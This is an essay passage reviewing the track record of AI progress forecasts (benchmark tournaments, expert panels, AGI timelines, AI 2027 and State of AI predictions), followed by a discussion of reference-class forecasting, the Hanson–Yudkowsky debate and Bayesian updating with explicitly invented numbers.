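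*Situational Awareness* also contained predictions about industry and politics. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider's assessment, rates three of the eight major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. These ratings don't give a hit rate, because half of the predictions have no result and "on track" doesn't mean correct.

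The forecast of AGI by 2027 is also still unresolved. Anthropic similarly forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, using a more precise definition of "powerful AI" than Anthropic's.

### Tournaments and expert panels

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They had to predict the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June 2022:

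| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%.

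The size of the error on MATH is partly due to luck. The best score had been about 7% until Google's Minerva reached 50.3% on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until June 2025, so they would still have been wrong about that date by about three years.

They also had little reason to try hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. In addition, the website limited how wide some of their ranges could be. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast that had neither problem. Its members gave the MATH score only about a 25% chance of exceeding 50% by 2026.

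Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Users of Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, forecast slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%.

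Steinhardt had also written down the reasons for his forecasts, so he could check whether he was right about the causes. He had expected most of the improvement on MMLU to come from larger models, and it did. On MATH, part of the improvement probably came from training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to improve, but mainly through changes in how people used the models rather than how developers trained them. Few forecasters state their causal claims explicitly enough to be checked this way.

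A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to have known answers. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
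|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the table is weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures a chance of about 1 in 32,000.

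The same participants were too optimistic about physical technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Green hydrogen also remained much more expensive than either group had predicted.

Across all the resolved questions, individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median of their forecasts did not clearly beat it. This is partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which suit trend extrapolation. But extrapolation would have been little help in forecasting MATH scores before Minerva, because they had barely changed for a year.

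The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says this suggests that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

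A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% corresponds to about two. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was wrong about the score, but this result alone isn't enough to conclude that it was far wrong about the models' ability.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizons are better evidence that experts underestimate AI progress. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the longest task a model could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

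The median expert also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours is about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than ten months even at the slowest rate METR has reported, seven months per doubling. The experts' date is therefore reasonable only if progress slows sharply or the measure stops working.

### Moving dates for general AI

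Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but the predicted dates have moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Metaculus estimates have dropped from about 50 years away to about five years away, counting from 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. In a large survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

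Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict which way new evidence will move their forecasts. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that they reacted too slowly, although one large surprise could also explain it. In either case, the new dates could still be wrong, because forecasters who underestimated language models could now expect AGI too soon.

The dates also depend heavily on definitions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. In this forecast, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could consistently accept both the panel's date and the Metaculus date for a weakly general system.

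### Scenarios and yearly predictions

Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly and lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The blog's author worked with him on his next scenario, so this assessment is not fully independent.

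That next scenario, AI 2027, came out in April 2025 and contained many measurable predictions. AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029. The team had said from the start that the scenario was faster than its median expectation, so the 65% figure overstates how wrong its actual expectations were.

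*AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, calls this remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in late September. Even if 82% counts as reaching the target, agents took 179 days from the forecast's publication to get there. Progress was therefore at 84% of the predicted pace if "mid-2025" means the end of August, but only 49% if it means the end of June.

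The average of 65% also combines very different results. AI companies' revenue was higher than in the scenario, according to a team member's reply on Second Thoughts. The measure of how much AI speeds up programmers scored only 17%, but the team had compared a new, more cautious estimate for February 2026 with its old estimate for April 2025. Most of the shortfall came from this revision, not from slower growth in the speed-up.

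*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that the team's expected dates had become slightly earlier after the grading.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them in the next. It counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions, and 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses for the 2025 edition. Overall, 33 of the 69 predictions (48%) were full hits. Including partial hits raises the share to 67%.

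The team says its misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, but this happened later. With half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on ten predictions about industry, including adoption and products, and 44% on eight about hardware. With so few predictions, the difference could easily be chance.

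Individual predictions about sweeping change have done worse. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a bet that AGI, defined as the ability to prove theorems as well as the person betting, would exist by the end of 2025. It also marks as false a 60%-confidence forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. It calls Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false".

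### Where forecasters err

Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low, while forecasts of broader effects, autonomy and physical technology have often been too high. But there are exceptions on both sides:

| Forecast | Progress compared with the forecast | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of larger GPT-type models (2020) | About as predicted on average | The forecaster |
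| MATH and MMLU in 2022 (2021) | Much faster | The contest's organiser |
| Recognising altered images in 2022 (2021) | Slower | The contest's organiser |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold (2022) | Much faster | The tournament's organiser |
| Carbon capture in 2024 (2022) | Much slower | The tournament's organiser |
| AI-generated propaganda (2021) | Slower | A later collaborator |
| Open-source models fading (2024) | Did not happen | An outsider |
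| AI 2027's quantitative measures (2025) | Slower | The forecasters |
| AI companies' revenue in AI 2027 (2025) | Faster | The forecasters |

Many of these forecasts came from different groups of people. The forecasters who underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark were mostly generalists, while those who predicted AGI within a year were unusually optimistic about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a case in which forecasters overshot, and finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Comparing one group's benchmark forecasts with another group's forecasts about the world therefore partly measures how optimistic each group was.

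The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because the same people predicted both AI scores and progress in physical technologies such as carbon capture and hydrogen. They were too pessimistic about AI scores and too optimistic about the physical technologies. But those technologies are not AI, so the tournament can't show that people overestimate robots. The evidence for that is mostly well-known failed predictions, such as the early forecasts for self-driving cars. The State of AI team made the opposite mistake in one case, predicting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment is weak evidence of how fast robots improve.

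AI 2027 slightly overestimated progress on a coding benchmark and overestimated how much AI would help programmers, but it underestimated revenue. These errors don't fit a simple rule that forecasters overestimate deployment. People may pay for a system long before it can work unsupervised, so forecasters need to predict revenue and autonomy separately.

Whether a prediction about AI's forecasting ability came true can depend on the comparison used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI has probably caught up on the institute's own benchmark. If so, Cowen was right and Silver was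 far too pessimistic. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus contests and other studies, still places the best human forecasters ahead.

Self-grading biases this record less than might be expected. The AI 2027 and State of AI teams both published unflattering results, and the State of AI team gives a reason for every verdict so that readers can dispute it. Selection bias is harder to correct. Forecasters who never revisit their predictions are missing from the record, and those who do may be the ones who expected to have done well.

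## The argument over reference classes, and how to combine the evidence

Suppose a company demonstrates a shirt-folding robot and calls it a GPT-1. A forecaster estimating the robot's chance of a capability jump has to decide which past cases to count. In the long-run cost records, the base rate of a jump was 9% for all technologies and 100% for hardware, and the robot belongs to both classes.

Philosophers call the choice between such classes the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help much, because narrow classes have few members. Suppose she finds ten earlier household robots controlled by neural networks, and two of them made a jump. The 95% confidence interval for the jump rate would run from about 3% to 56%. A thousand assorted technologies would give a precise rate, but most of them would have little in common with the robot.

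### Where the outside view has worked

*Planning for the planning fallacy* traces the use of reference classes in forecasting to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who thought experts' predictions were too extreme and too confident. In their procedure, an expert picks a reference class and works out how outcomes in it were distributed. She then makes her own estimate for the new case and moves it towards the class average. The harder such outcomes are to predict, the further she moves it.

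Kahneman had made this mistake himself, on a team writing a school curriculum that expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague how similar teams had done. By Kahneman's account in McKinsey Quarterly, the colleague estimated that 40% had failed and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. He came to call reasoning from similar cases the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case itself the inside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to see each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

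Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the idea into a planning method called reference class forecasting. Suppose 80 of 100 past tram lines cost at most 50% more than planned. A city that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would add 50% to its planners' estimate. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the method's first use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and the British, Danish and Swiss governments have adopted similar rules.

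Official adoption doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and tram lines are an easy case because cities have built so many of them. *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management*, in strategy+business, warns that comparable projects are harder to find when the technology is new and unfamiliar.

Some of the clearest experimental support comes from everyday tasks. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a study in which people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. They said they had finished similar tasks one day early in the past,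 so their own history would have given a nearly perfect forecast.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky accepts these results but doubts that they apply to AI. A forecaster can predict a student's next essay from the last ten because the same habits produce them all, and the next essay will resemble the past ones about as much as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of advanced AI has no comparable set of past cases.

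The economist Robin Hanson had already disagreed with Yudkowsky about this in a mailing-list exchange. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) suggests collecting past predictions of events that people said were unlike anything before, then checking how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that someone who already has an answer in mind will choose a class that supports it. He asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually an improvement.

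Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". One writer classed the belief in transformative AI with prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson compared transformative AI to the arrival of farming and industry, each of which made the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled the class they picked. Yudkowsky would rather ignore the labels and ask what the listed cases imply about the new one.

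The same test works on the label "GPT-1". Someone might call a robot that folds six shirts out of ten "GPT-1" and predict that it will fold nearly all of them in two years. Without the label, the evidence for this prediction is that OpenAI trained a program to predict the words of books in 2018, and in 2020 trained one 1,500 times larger on web text, which could add numbers. Applying that evidence to a shirt-folding robot clearly requires a separate argument.

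Hanson answered that the two views differ only in degree. An outside view uses simple features that have proved useful in many cases, while an inside view relies on ideas about hidden mechanisms and longer chains of reasoning. He wanted to see the track record of ideas such as "self-improving" before giving them much weight. He also denied trying to end the discussion, since warning that a type of argument tends to be weak doesn't stop anyone from making it.

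Both have a point. The successes with essays and shopping don't show that a loose historical class will work for AI, but a poor class doesn't make intuition reliable either. A forecaster can answer much of Yudkowsky's objection by choosing her reference classes before she looks at the outcomes and reporting the result for each one.

### How lumpy is progress?

Hanson starts from the assumption that AI will progress much as computer science and other technologies have. In AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that people in each earlier AI boom also pointed to impressive demonstrations, so he wanted evidence that the current boom was different. Language models have since become everyday products, which is some evidence of a difference, but it doesn't settle his larger claim that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

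He puts particular weight on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big steps. In his reading of the research, most innovation consists of many small improvements. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat top Go players, was a lump, but one no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

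Lumpiness has a large effect on forecasts with short deadlines. Suppose two prototypes each need five more years on average before they make a jump. One needs a single discovery that could come at any time, and the other needs 20 small improvements that arrive at random, about four a year.

| | Chance of a jump within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery | 45% | 86% |
| Twenty small improvements | 2% | over 99% |

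A forecaster who knows only the average wait can't tell whether three years is plausible.

AI Impacts also starts from history, using the very low rate of large jumps across technologies, and then asks whether AI has features that justify a higher rate. One possible feature is that developers can copy a finished AI system onto many machines at once. But this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Looking for the same feature in past technologies is a good check on claims that a prototype is special. It is less useful when few past technologies had the feature, since the historical rate then provides little evidence about its effect. AI Impacts itself says it is an open question whether AI justifies a higher rate.

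Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect smooth progress. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people work towards it, and in fields with a lot of spending most progress is gradual. New approaches usually start out worse than existing ones, but in an important field people notice a promising approach and invest in it before it overtakes the old one, so outsiders can watch it catch up.

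The theory's weak point is what counts as a field. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any sudden success, a defender of the theory can define the field narrowly enough that it looks empty. The defender can reply that progress should look jumpier in a narrow field and smoother in a broad one, where many separate advances average out. That is reasonable, but it yields a prediction only if someone names the field beforehand.

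In an argument with Christiano in late 2021, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the reports about it were true. He did not regard the area as neglected, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. Whether the program counts against Christiano depends on whether the field is taken to be game-playing AI, which was crowded, or learning from a few hours of play, which had attracted less work. Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had noted a small piece of evidence in Christiano's favour.

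A capability jump within three years could happen under either view, since smooth progress can also be fast. The views differ more on how much warning there will be. If Christiano is right, a forecaster should look for heavy investment and a performance curve that is already rising.

### Vague terms and views of history

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists the methods he has heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. His impression is that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. People then give the other methods credit that only reference classes deserve. He wants forecasters to drop the term and name the method they are using.

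By Kokotajlo's definitions, an analogy such as "GPT-1" is like a reference class but with lower standards. One reviewer thought that banning the term "outside view" went too far, since people also misuse words like "truth", and proposed asking speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this proposal "very sensible" but stood by his own. *The outside view isn't magic* keeps the term for a more modest purpose, checking a forecast against the results of similar projects. If the forecast is much more optimistic, either the forecaster's model is missing something or the forecaster is biased.

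Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, see the dispute over transformative AI as mainly about history, not technology. They place a heavy burden of proof on people who expect a transformation, who must show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that history follows stable long-run patterns, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They consider this difficult but not impossible, especially for those who claim only that a transformation is likely.

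Sceptics also rely on assumptions about history. The forecaster Theodore Modis often models growth with S-curves. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Modis offered the figure only as an illustration, but the gap shows how hard it is to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve. On the standard curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When 10% of people are online, this rate is 86% of its initial value if the ceiling is 72%, and 89% if the ceiling is 92%. Early data are rarely precise enough to distinguish the two curves, and a prototype provides even less data.

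Forecasts about prototypes avoid some of these problems. A forecaster can check three years later whether a robot folds shirts reliably without settling whether machines can be truly intelligent.

### Updating a base rate

Once she has a base rate, the forecaster can combine it with evidence about one prototype using Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the evidence is among successes as among failures. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of prototypes eventually make a large gain, and that developers find a clean scaling curve for 60% of these successes and 20% of the failures. The likelihood ratio is 3. Among 1,000 prototypes, 60 successes and 180 failures have a clean curve, so the chance of success for a prototype with one is

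60 / (60 + 180) = 25%

If the base rate is 40% instead, 240 successes and 120 failures have a clean curve, and the chance is 67%. The table shows the result for evidence of different strengths:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% | 87% |

The choice of reference class can matter more than the evidence. Going from a base rate of 10% to one of 40% multiplies the odds by six, while the scaling curve multiplies them by three. A forecaster who finds both classes equally plausible can average the base rates to 25%, which the curve then raises to 50%. She should still report the range from 25% to 67% that the two classes give, because the single figure doesn't show how much the forecast depends on the class.

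She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If her reference class is "neural networks that scale smoothly", its base rate already reflects the clean curve. Overlapping evidence causes a similar error. Suppose generous funding is twice as common among successes as among failures. Multiplying the odds by 3 for the curve and by 2 for the funding would raise a 10% base rate to 40%. But if every prototype with a clean curve has generous funding, because only rich laboratories can afford to train several sizes, the funding adds no information and the answer is still 25%.

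### When the reported cases are biased

The likelihood ratio of 3 may be too high, because researchers often go back to a famous success and measure how it scaled but rarely do this for a forgotten failure. Suppose clean curves are on record for 20% of the failures, but would have been found for 40% if the failures had been tested the same way as the successes. The true ratio is then 60% to 40%, or 1.5, and a clean curve raises a 10% base rate to only 14%.

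Developers can also choose which curve to publish. If a team tries three independent measures and shows the best one, the chance that at least one looks clean is

1 − (1 − 0.6)³ ≈ 94% for a success

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 49% for a failure

The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.9, and the result for a 10% base rate falls from 25% to 18%. A developer could prevent this loss by naming the measure before training the models.

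Selection bias can distort the base rate at the same time. In the first section's invented example, 10% of all prototypes made a jump, compared with 80% of those a writer remembered. Starting from 80% with a likelihood ratio of 3 gives a 92% probability of a jump, while starting from 10% with a ratio of 1.5 gives 14%.

### Chaining the claims

For the whole scaling analogy to be right, the gain also has to come within three years and by scale alone. Each further probability has to be conditional, meaning that it applies only to cases in which the earlier claims came true. Suppose 1,000 prototypes with clean curves turn out as follows:

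| | By scale alone | Other causes needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain within three years | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Large gain later | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No large gain | — | — | 750 |

Of the 250 large gains, 150 (60%) came within three years, and scale alone caused 90 of those 150 (60%). The chance of all three claims is therefore

0.25 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 9%

Scale alone caused 100 of the 250 large gains overall, or 40%. Using that figure in the last step would give 6%, which is too low because the gains from scale alone mostly came early. In another field, the same method could give a figure that is too high.

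With the higher base rate, the chance of a large gain is 67%. If the other two probabilities stay the same, the chance that all three claims are true is 24%. Even the optimist in this example should therefore expect the full analogy to fail about three times out of four.

The base rate also has to match the first claim in the chain. If the original 10% counted only gains within three years, and the likelihood ratio was for that outcome too, then the 25% already includes the deadline. Multiplying by a separate 60% for the deadline would count the deadline twice and give 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 9%. The correct answer is 0.25 × 0.60 = 15%, where the 60% covers the rest of the chain.
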